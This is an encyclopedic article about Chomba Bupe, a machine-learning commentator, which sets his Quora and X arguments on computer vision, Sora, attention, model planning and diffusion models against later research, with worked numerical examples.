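# Chomba Bupe: machine-learning developer and online commentator on AI

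## Engineering background, computer-vision work and writing on Quora and Medium

Chomba Bupe is a technology entrepreneur who comments online about machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from explicit rules. Bupe has a long-standing interest in computer vision, which is software that extracts information from images, such as what objects they show and where. More recently, Bupe has posted threads on X about generative AI, covering language models and image and video generators.

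Bupe's X profile (@ChombaBupe) reads "Tech entrepreneur | machine intelligence". That description doesn't include a country, employer or product, and no first-hand statement of a nationality or a named software project has turned up elsewhere. Bupe has written briefly about their own education and work in a thread from New Year's Day 2025 about learning machine learning, and in a few sentences of an older Quora answer about problems the field had not solved.

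### How Bupe learned machine learning

In the thread of 1 January 2025, Bupe described coming to machine learning with an engineering education and taking a hands-on approach. They named four prerequisites: linear algebra, numerical optimization, differential calculus, and probability and information theory. Even a tiny example of training, the process of adjusting a program to data, uses all four.

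Most of the systems Bupe writes about are neural networks. James Loy's beginner's tutorial *How to build your own Neural Network from scratch in Python* (2018) describes a neural network as a mathematical function that maps an input to a desired output, without the usual comparison to brains. The function is made of layers of simple units. Each layer uses linear algebra to multiply a list of numbers by a grid of adjustable numbers, called weights. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, which lets several layers together do more than one layer could.

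Suppose a network classifies a handwritten digit as 3, 8 or 5, and its last layer gives these options scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be read as probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11, so 3 gets the highest probability at 0.67, followed by 8 at 0.24 and 5 at 0.09.

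The digit is in fact an 8. To measure how bad the answer was, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct digit, a quantity from information theory. It would be 0 if the network had put all its probability on 8. It is 1.41 here. Calculus then gives the slope of this penalty with respect to each score, meaning how fast the penalty rises as the score goes up. For softmax the slope has a very simple form: the probability itself for a wrong digit, and the probability minus 1 for the right one. Gradient descent moves each number a little way against its slope. With a step size of 1, the program just subtracts the slopes from the scores:

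| Digit | Score before | Probability before | Slope | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 8 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The penalty falls from 1.41 to 0.60, and the network now gives 8 the highest score. In real training, the program adjusts the weights rather than editing the scores directly. It works backwards through the layers to find the slope for every weight that contributed to the scores, shifts all the weights a little, and moves on to the next batch of images. Numerical optimization is the study of how to do this well, including how large a step to take and how to keep the correction for one image from worsening the answers for thousands of others.

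Many people learned the subject the way Bupe describes. Loy wrote the tutorial after building a network without TensorFlow, a Google software library that handles the calculus automatically, to understand the inner workings. A year later Loy counted more than 450,000 views. In *quora session* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence described a more academic route that starts with really good foundations, particularly in mathematics, and continues with a PhD under a supervisor who knows how the international research community works. Bupe's four subjects would provide those foundations.

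### Quora in the 2010s

Around 2015, both students and famous professors could find a large readership on Quora for answers about machine learning. Mayo's *Top 10 Quora Machine Learning Writers and Their Best Advice* reproduced the site's ranking from September 2015. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, came first with 68,379 views. Matthew Lai, a master's student at Imperial College London, came ninth with 20,505. View counts don't show whether an answer was correct. Bengio answered a question about which of two network designs to prefer, and one of the ten writers answered "Probably not" to the question of whether a job in machine learning requires a PhD.

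Quora had over 100 million unique visitors a month by November 2016, according to *Scaling Quality On Quora Using Machine Learning* (Garg, 2016), a talk by one of its engineering managers. Other sites also republished selected answers, including Bupe's, which appeared on Data Science Central, a website for people who work with data.

The republished page has no date. Bupe mentions algorithms that beat humans on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which researchers first reported in 2015. In the Data Science Central listing that begins with Le's *Top 10 Neural Network Architectures*, Bupe's piece appears directly above Loy's tutorial. The site's version of that tutorial opens with a note that Loy added after a year, and a copy from November 2018 lacks it. If the listing runs from newest to oldest, Data Science Central republished Bupe's answer after November 2018, probably in 2019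 or later.

It is not known when Bupe first posted the answer on Quora, which keeps its pages out of the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages. In March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Quora's explanation that writers should be able to delete old answers or make them anonymous, and that an archive would prevent this. No Medium article or other Quora answer by Bupe has turned up.

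### Games and the machine that "sees"

Bupe began the answer *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning* by saying that, to Bupe's knowledge, people did not consider any problem in the field solved, recently or in the past, whatever impression the press gave. Bupe did not mean this as an attack on researchers, writing that they take on relatively simple problems in the hope of collectively solving the bigger ones and that "that is just how research works."

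The first example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which had announced that it would "solve intelligence" and was working on programs that play games. Bupe thought this made sense because games are complex enough to be worth studying, yet have simple rules that a player must learn to earn a reward. They also run much faster than real time, so a program on powerful hardware can gain years of experience in a day.

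Bupe was, if anything, too cautious about speed. In 2018 OpenAI's program for the battle game Dota 2 was playing about 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. His other claim, that games isolate something useful for harder problems, took longer to test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself (Lai, the student in Quora's top ten, was by then one of its developers). DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematical proof, and in 2024 the resulting system, AlphaProof, helped it reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is decent evidence for Bupe's view, although a formal proof has a lot in common with a game, because the rules are exact and a computer can check the result immediately.

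In one answer, Bupe recalled starting a very ambitious project to build a machine that "sees". After realising how hard vision is, they scaled it down to a simpler, clearer goal that they were able to carry out. Bupe claimed only to have worked on "a small niche area", which they considered better than solving nothing at all. The answer does not name the software or identify the niche.

### From flat boxes to solid ones

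Bupe then turned to object detection, in which a program finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. They wrote that most of this work recovers two-dimensional boxes and allows only limited variation in how the objects look. Real objects have a pose, meaning a position and orientation in three dimensions, and Bupe called extending a two-dimensional detector to recover it "not trivial".

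A two-dimensional box needs four numbers, two for the position of a corner and two for width and height. A three-dimensional box needs up to nine, with three for position, three for size and up to three for orientation. Driving software often uses seven, with only one angle for orientation, because cars on a road turn left and right but rarely tilt much.

A photograph doesn't contain the five extra numbers, because it flattens depth. In a simple camera, the height of an object in the picture equals the focal length times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 15 metres away is 100 pixels tall in the picture. So is a toy car 15 centimetres tall and 1.5 metres away. The same flat box fits both, so a program needs the car's real height, or an estimate of it, to calculate the distance.

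Even when the program guesses correctly, small measurement errors affect its estimate more as distance increases. At 60 metres the real car takes up 25 pixels. If the program measures 24, it estimates the distance as 62.5 metres, which is 2.5 metres too far.

Scoring is also harsher for 3D boxes. Benchmarks usually divide the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the total region they cover. A 2D box shifted by 7% of its size along both axes scores 0.76, while a 3D box shifted by 7% along all three scores 0.67. KITTI, a well-known driving benchmark, requires 0.7 for a car, so the same relative error would pass in 2D but fail in 3D. Training data are scarcer too, because anyone can draw a rectangle on a photograph, while an accurate 3D box usually requires a laser scanner or some other measurement of depth.

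Bupe was right about the difficulty, and others saw it too. TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI’s greatest achievements* (2020) covers a conference speech in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed the limits of convolutional networks, then the standard design for vision. Such a network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which helps it to recognise a cup whether it is on the left or the right. It works less well when the cup is upside down or much closer to the camera. Hinton's alternative, the capsule network, was an attempt to represent the pose of an object and its parts explicitly. It was never widely adopted, but the concern that led Hinton to it was close to Bupe's.

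### MNIST, ImageNet and the meaning of "solved"

Bupe acknowledged that researchers had solved two datasets, but he discounted both successes. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, all centred and scaled to the same size. Good programs misread well under 1% of the test images. Bupe called it a toy problem compared with the variation of digits in the real world. It is hard to disagree, since house numbers, for example, aren't centred before a camera reads them.

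The version of ImageNet that researchers used for competitions has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2015 a Microsoft team reported that its network's five best guesses missed the correct category for 4.94% of test images, against an estimated 5.1% for a human. The human figure came mainly from one researcher, who had to learn to tell 120 dog breeds apart. Beating that score is impressive, but the test is unusual, and Bupe called such victories "just a small part of the full picture" compared with what human vision handles every day.

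Experiments published in 2019 support Bupe here. A team at Berkeley collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as it could, and existing networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. A group led from MIT built ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions, from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds. Networks that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points on these photographs, although people easily recognize objects in such scenes, such as an upturned chair on a bed.

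Later models closed much of that gap. By 2022 a Google model, CoCa, classified about 83% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. In 2026 general-purpose AI models routinely identify and describe everyday objects in ordinary photographs without a fixed list of categories, so Bupe's answer is out of date as a description of recognition. Driverless taxis, which depend on three-dimensional detection, now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though the largest service, Waymo, uses laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. The old ambiguity remains in a single photograph, and software gets around it by learning how large things usually are.

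The sweeping first claim, that nobody considered any machine-learning problem solved, is weaker than the remarks about vision. Bupe's own examples seem to conflict with it unless one separates a dataset, which is a fixed collection with a score, from the ability it is supposed to measure, as Bupe presumably intended. But researchers were also making progress on some broader problems. In 2006 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed among the field's open questions how to transfer what a program learns on one task to related tasks. By 2019 researchers were routinely training one large network and adapting it to many jobs, and it seems fair to call that question solved. Another item on Mitchell's list, a program that never stops learning, is still open.

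It is also hard to say what would have counted against Bupe's claim. If solving vision means matching everything people do with their eyes, nearly any result will fall short. Kevin Murphy, a research scientist at Google, answered a similar question on Quora with a claim that was easier to prove wrong. In *The Most Unresolved Problem In Machine Learning*, he picked unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data, and doubted that a program should aim to make the observed data as probable as possible. Large language models have since made a great deal of progress with exactly that aim. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text.

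## Threads on X in 2024: video generators, function fitting and attention

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a program that turns a written description into up to a minute of video. Bupe posted threads about it that day and on 16 and 18 February.

### Sora and the "physics engine"

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora as a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise. Software compresses each training video and cuts it into patches, small blocks that cover part of the picture for a short time. The training program adds noise to the patches, and a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, learns to predict the clean ones. To make a new video, Sora starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt, with no hand-written rules about gravity or solid objects.

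Even so, OpenAI noticed that people and scenery in Sora's videos often stayed consistent as the camera moved, and that a painter's strokes could remain on the canvas. It concluded that scaling, or training larger models with more data and computing power, was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world." It also admitted Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

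Bupe described Sora's output as a remix of its training footage, complained that OpenAI had not sought consent to use that footage, and argued that a program can predict the planets' positions without having recovered the theory of gravity.

The complaint about consent is hard to check, because OpenAI's report doesn't say what the training videos were. In March 2024 the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told *The Wall Street Journal* that they were publicly available and licensed, but she wasn't sure whether any came from YouTube. Licensed videos come with someone's permission, but a video can be publicly available without anyone having agreed to its use in training, so Bupe was probably right about a good part of the footage.

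In his thread of 18 February, Bupe attacked the description of Sora as a "data-driven physics engine" by Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia. In a follow-up reprinted in Envisioning's *The Simulation Issue*, Fan wrote that Sora "learns a physics engine implicitly in the neural parameters by gradient descent." An ordinary physics engine, such as one in a video game, stores the positions and speeds of objects. To simulate a falling ball, it slightly increases the ball's downward speed at each step, moves the ball accordingly and then draws the picture.

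The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, made much the same objection as Bupe. He thought Sora was at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, which is different from how it works, and pointed to videos with levitating chairs and people who vanish. These errors show that Sora was a bad simulator, but not whether it had learned some physics poorly or none at all, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what it was trained on.

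### Balls that turn round

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided that problem by making all their training videos in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The team was mostly from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The videos showed coloured balls moving at a steady speed, colliding, or falling in an arc. The researchers trained video models of several sizes from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million of these clips. At test time, a model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. They measured error as the average gap between the ball's true velocity and its velocity in the generated video.

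For steady motion, a model with 310 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This is nearly perfect, because the measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

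The study's project page shows a revealing failure by a model trained on fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When the researchers showed it a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round after the first few frames. No law of motion allows that, but the clips of balls moving left may have been the closest match in the model's training data. In another test, the training set had red balls and blue squares, and a blue ball turned into a square. Both results strongly support calling the output a remix.

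The models did much better at interpolation (estimating values between observed data points) than at extrapolation (estimating values outside the observed region). For collisions, the error stayed small even when the researchers left a large gap in the middle of the range of training speeds.

They also tested new combinations of familiar things. Each scene had a red ball and four objects out of eight types, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing, trained the model on up to 60 others, and counted how many generated videos looked physically implausible:

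| Combinations in training | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

If training videos cover enough combinations, a model can handle most new ones by remixing, without knowing a general law, and the internet has many videos to train on. The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* quotes Bingyi Kang, one of the researchers, as saying that with good enough coverage of one specific scenario, "an overfitted world model is possible". Such a model would be narrower than the general one OpenAI had promised.

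### Video generators in 2026

Later generators are far larger than these toy models and still get school-level mechanics wrong. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of objects within the same video. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together, and a viewer can check this without knowing the scale or frame rate. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two measurements to their sum. If one block takes 2 seconds and the other 3, the video scores 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

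None of the six generators averaged more than 0.42 over eight kinds of motion, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Google's Omni reached 0.85 on the ramps. On momentum, where a ball hits a block and pushes it along, no model scored above 0.08. Increasing a model's size seems to help, but unevenly. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 rose from 0.205 to 0.419 when it went from 5 to 14 billion parameters, while Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 gained only 0.05 from a larger increase. These results don't fit well with Thozhiyoor and colleagues' finding that a larger network does not improve physical consistency.

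*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated video correctly shows an apple falling, the model may have learned the scene's dynamics, or it may just be following a text prompt that said the apple falls.

Some of the newest evidence goes against Bupe. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) describes a video model that learned to predict how an object swings when its support shakes. The model was not rewarded for obeying physics during training, but even in cases it had not seen, its videos followed a law governing this motion. It failed when given only a single frame to start from, perhaps because a still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

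Video models can also learn rules in puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with up to three boxes, and on a path-drawing puzzle with boards up to 8 by 8. It then tested them with four or five boxes and on a 9-by-9 board. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of these harder puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32–51%, and extra training raised this to 38–74%. On the larger boards, the solutions were longer than any training video, so the models can't have been replaying one. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) reports that a model trained on grid mazes with only horizontal and vertical moves made diagonal moves when a maze had no grid.

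Bupe's view of Sora in 2024 holds up well. As a description of what video models can ever learn, "remix" is too strong.

### Predicting planets

The comparison with planets comes from the history of astronomy. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where Mars will be next year. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force equal to a constant times the product of the two masses, divided by the square of the distance between them. The same law also covers tides and cannonballs, which an ellipse fitted to Mars can't predict.

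Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran almost exactly the test that Bupe's argument calls for. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predicted positions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, and did not include distance. Four other samples each produced a different nonsensical formula. When the researchers used the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law.

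In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced much of this failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

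With 100 past positions, the network's internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step *t*

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *t*²

and the acceleration comes from the sun's pull. So a general-purpose network can arrive at the force after all, if someone restricts what it sees. But the networks that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions. Training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler, which is Bupe's point. And the researchers knew which quantity to look for inside the network, whereas Newton did not.

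In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) extends the argument to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at finding patterns and are getting good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing an explanation when data are scarce. This is a position paper, and its claim that models lack such a mechanism is difficult to test.

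### The lookup table inside a theorem

Fitting an ellipse to old positions is a case of function fitting. In April 2024 Bupe wrote a thread about the universal approximation theorem, a famous theorem about function fitting. The textbook chapter *The Universal Approximation Theorem* presents the version that Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989, which concerns networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some such network stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. People sometimes take this to mean that a neural network can learn anything.

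One way to prove it for a function of one variable is to build a lookup table. For *x*² between 0 and 1, the table can divide the interval into ten equal bins and store the square of each bin's midpoint. The input 0.37 falls in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4, whose midpoint is 0.35, so the table returns 0.1225. The true value is 0.1369. The worst error is just under 0.1, at *x* = 1. It shrinks as more bins are added, and with 100 bins it is about 0.01.

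A network can reproduce the table using two units for each bin. One switches on steeply at the bin's left edge and the other at its right edge, so the first minus the second is about 1 inside the bin and 0 elsewhere. The network multiplies this difference by the bin's stored value and adds up the results for all the bins.

The table has no entry at *x* = 2, so the network built from it returns about 0 instead of the correct answer, 4. The theorem is still true because it only covered the range from 0 to 1. It also doesn't cover training. Wikipedia's *Universal approximation theorem* calls such results existence theorems, which guarantee that a suitable network exists but don't provide a way to find its weights or state exactly how large it must be. Bupe also wrote in 2024 about scaling and about the gap between computing anything and learning anything, which the theorem leaves open.

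Trained networks are not lookup tables, though. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a table with ten bins per pixel would need 10⁷⁸⁴ entries. Networks learn to read the digits from 60,000 examples, so they must be using some regularity that a table ignores. They also produce outputs beyond the range of their training data. Many modern networks are made of straight-line pieces, and the last piece continues past that range. A network that had fitted *x*² well up to 1, where the slope is about 2, would return roughly 3 at *x* = 2, instead of the correct 4. A network can make this kind of error however well it fits the range it was trained on.

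### Attention over long contexts

In November 2024 Bupe wrote about attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from the tokens in its context (the text it is working on). The model gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula, which never produces a weight of exactly zero, and takes a weighted average. Bupe argued that in a long context the many small weights add up and blur everything together.

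Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. Raising *e* to these scores gives about 148 for the relevant token and 1 for each of the others. With 100 others, the relevant token's weight is 148/248, or about 0.60. With 10,000 others, it is 148/10,148, or about 0.015, so the average consists almost entirely of irrelevant material.

The obvious reply is that a model can learn to give the relevant token a larger score:

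| Score of the relevant token | 100 others | 10,000 others | 1,000,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The score only has to rise slowly as the context grows. To keep half the weight, it must equal the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. A context 100 times longer needs a score only 4.6 points higher.

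But a trained model can't raise its scores indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), which came out a month before Bupe's threads, proves that with a fixed vocabulary, attention in a standard transformer must eventually spread out as the number of tokens grows. As a partial fix, it proposes adjusting the softmax "temperature", a number that divides all the scores, while the model is running. For example, a temperature of 0.42 turns a score of 5 into about 12.

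Learning large scores may also be difficult. According to *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025), as weights shrink towards 1 divided by the context length, the gradients used in training become too small for effective learning. However, *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, from a 2026 conference, shows that the weighted average can need many more tokens to settle than ordinary statistical intuition suggests, especially when attention is more selective. Bupe's limit is real, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish whether a working model gets near it.

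Tests of working models suggest that the blur is less damaging than Bupe's argument implies. Google had already reported in early 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a sentence planted in up to 10 million tokens of text more than 99% of the time. NoLiMa, a harder test from early 2025, avoids shared key words between the question and the passage that answers it. On that test, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. But if length alone made single tokens impossible to pick out, Gemini should have failed the first test, so GPT-4o probably had trouble recognising which passage should get a high score.

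## Threads on X from 2025: memorised answers, planning, image generation and training data

Bupe had described Sora's videos as a remix of its training footage. In 2025, Bupe made similar arguments about language models and image generators, starting with the trend of giving chatbots IQ tests.

### IQ tests and search engines

In February 2025 Bupe compared giving a large language model an IQ test to testing a search engine on answers it has already indexed. They argued that the right baseline is a program that looks up answers in the training set.

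IQ scores rank people on a scale that test designers set so that the average is 100 and about 98% of people score below 130. The ranking only works if the people taking the test haven't seen the questions, and a language model's training data may include them, with answers, from a web forum. Reisner (2025) made the same complaint about AI tests in general a month later, in *Chatbots Are Cheating on Their Benchmark Tests*.

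Suppose a model gets 32 of 40 questions right, and a lookup program finds 28 of the answers in the training data. If the model's 32 include all of those 28, it got only 4 of the other 12. With five options per question, blind guessing would get at least 4 right about one time in five. A model that got 11 of the 12 would be doing something that lookup can't.

The baseline is hard to run because companies rarely publish their training data, and because a lookup program needs a rule for when two questions count as the same. If the rule lets the program change the numbers or rotate the shapes, the program is already starting to solve problems.

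Unpublished questions mostly avoid this problem. Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives models a public test from Mensa Norway and another that has never been online. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. Bupe would expect a higher score on the public test, though the tests may also differ in difficulty. But a model that only looked up memorised answers should have scored far below 116 on the private test.

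A model that scores well on unpublished questions can't have looked up the final answers, but it could still have learned its methods from published examples and adapted them, as people do. The questions are also well defined, so these tests don't show whether a model can choose a question worth asking. And a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every step was sound.

### Does a model plan its rhymes?

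A language model writes one token at a time. In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, sometimes picks a rhyming word first and writes the line of verse towards it, instead of finding a rhyme only near the end of the line. Bupe called the evidence weak.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It produced a second line comparing his hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". To see how, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Working backwards from the last word, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team had set out to show that the model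 didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model at the line break, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Making the change at other tokens had no effect. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The plan affected the middle of the line too, because the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

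Bupe proposed instead that a model has encoder-like layers, which turn the text so far into an internal summary, and decoder-like layers, which turn the summary back into words. This could explain why "rabbit" is active early, because the first line mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it". It doesn't explain why changing that one concept at the line break rewrites the whole next line. If an encoder puts the line's last word into the summary and a decoder writes towards it, the process also looks very much like planning.

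Bupe had better grounds for doubting how general the result was. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic still told the public that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

Tests on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have given mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's internal state isn't enough, since a program that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but doesn't plan.

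They started with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models from Alibaba. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually got "an" right. Switching off its "accountant" features made it do worse on those sentences, so it does seem to plan one word ahead.

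Rhymes were harder for the 14-billion-parameter model, which rhymed about 60% of its couplets. The researchers could often push it towards a different rhyme. They then removed the last word of the line it had written under this influence and tested whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach, but found no clear sign of this. In most cases the model wrote much of the line with little planning, and near the end retrieved the sound it needed from earlier text. Anthropic's team had originally expected this kind of improvisation.

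Other researchers have proposed similar checks. *What's the plan?* (2026) also deletes the last word and measures how often the model restores the intended rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) swaps in the internal state from a poem with another rhyme and tests whether the output changes to match. *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) tried to reproduce the line-break result on open models but found no effect on the rhyme at that position for any pair of words. However, its method covers only features that directly produce a rhyming word, so it could miss a plan in another form.

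The evidence for the carrot poem is strong, so "weak" was too harsh for that case. It was a fair verdict on language models in general in March 2025, and it still is for small models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and the best current models are probably far larger than any they tested.

### Blending pixels

In May 2025 Bupe argued that diffusion models only blend pixels, and gave a formula:

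S3 = S1\*M1 + S2\*M2

Here S1 and S2 are source images, and M1 and M2 are masks that give each pixel a weight. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the first image and 100 in the second, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The new pixel's brightness is 200 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 130. If every weight is 0 or 1, the result is a collage.

This is closer to the mathematics than it may look. A diffusion model learns to estimate the clean image from a noisy one. If the training images were the only images that existed, the best estimate would be an average of them all, weighted towards those nearest to the noisy image.

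For example, two training images might have one pixel each, with brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel might be 6. If the typical size of the noise is 10, the images get weights of 0.475 and 0.525, so the best guess is 5.25. If the typical size is 1, the second image gets almost all the weight and the best guess is about 10. A model that did this perfectly would start by blending the training images and finish with an exact copy of one.

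Real models usually make new images, and Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of Stanford proposed an explanation in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A convolutional network removes noise from each pixel using only a limited neighbourhood around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. It therefore can't match the picture to a whole training image, so it compares each patch with patches from anywhere in any training image and averages the best matches. In this theory, a patch from the left of one photograph can end up on the right of a new image if it fits its neighbours, whereas Bupe's formula, taken literally, leaves every pixel where it was.

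They turned the theory into a formula that needs no training and ran it on the same starting noise as trained networks. For small convolutional networks, it predicted the finished images very well, with a median R² above 0.9. For a network that also used attention, the figure was about 0.77 on one collection of small photographs. The theory may also explain why image generators used to draw extra fingers, because in the last steps each part of the picture depends on a small neighbourhood, so nothing keeps the number of fingers on the whole hand correct.

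So blending describes some diffusion models well, provided they blend patches. It describes networks with attention less well, and the theory doesn't cover text prompts.

An experiment by Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Bupe's formula. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no pictures in common. When the sets were small, each network reproduced photographs from its own set. With about 100,000 photographs per set, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, so that face can't have depended much on any particular S1 or S2.

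### Predicting a sequence and knowing its source

On 12 July 2025 Bupe argued that predicting a sequence doesn't recover the process that produced it. He pointed to new research, probably the study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues, which Vafa (2025) had presented in a thread on X the day before. In that study, a transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but gave nonsensical laws of force. Vafa also reported in the thread that three leading language models, including OpenAI's o3, couldn't work out the remaining forces from a few examples when they weren't told what the numbers represented, though their training had covered Newton's laws.

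The study also looked at Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid. The researchers trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them a board, and the networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. They then trained a network further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, because the network had kept enough of the position to choose a legal move but had lost some of the rest.

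One counter-example is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a 2024 post that describes a hidden process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who sees only the digits has to infer the process's position in the cycle. Two 0s in a row reveal the position, because the first must be the random digit, so the next digit will be 1. Until then, the observer can only assign a probability to each position. Transformers trained on sequences from simple hidden processes represented such probabilities internally, in the geometric pattern that the theory predicted.

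The orbit result also depended on details of the set-up. Liu and colleagues found that the original network hadn't learned a good map of space. It represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud of points, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them. A similar network represented the force accurately only after they fixed this.

Bupe is right that good predictions don't prove a network has recovered the underlying process. But networks sometimes do recover part of that process, mainly when this is the easiest way to predict what comes next.

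### Curation as programming

In September 2025 Bupe argued that data curation is implicit programming, because the people who choose what a model learns from are indirectly writing the program. This is a reasonable description of much of a chatbot's training. Companies pay people to write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025, is a harder case. DeepSeek took a language model with only basic training and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no worked solutions to copy. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and software checked them. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

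Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The training program subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives each correct answer a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The scores determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

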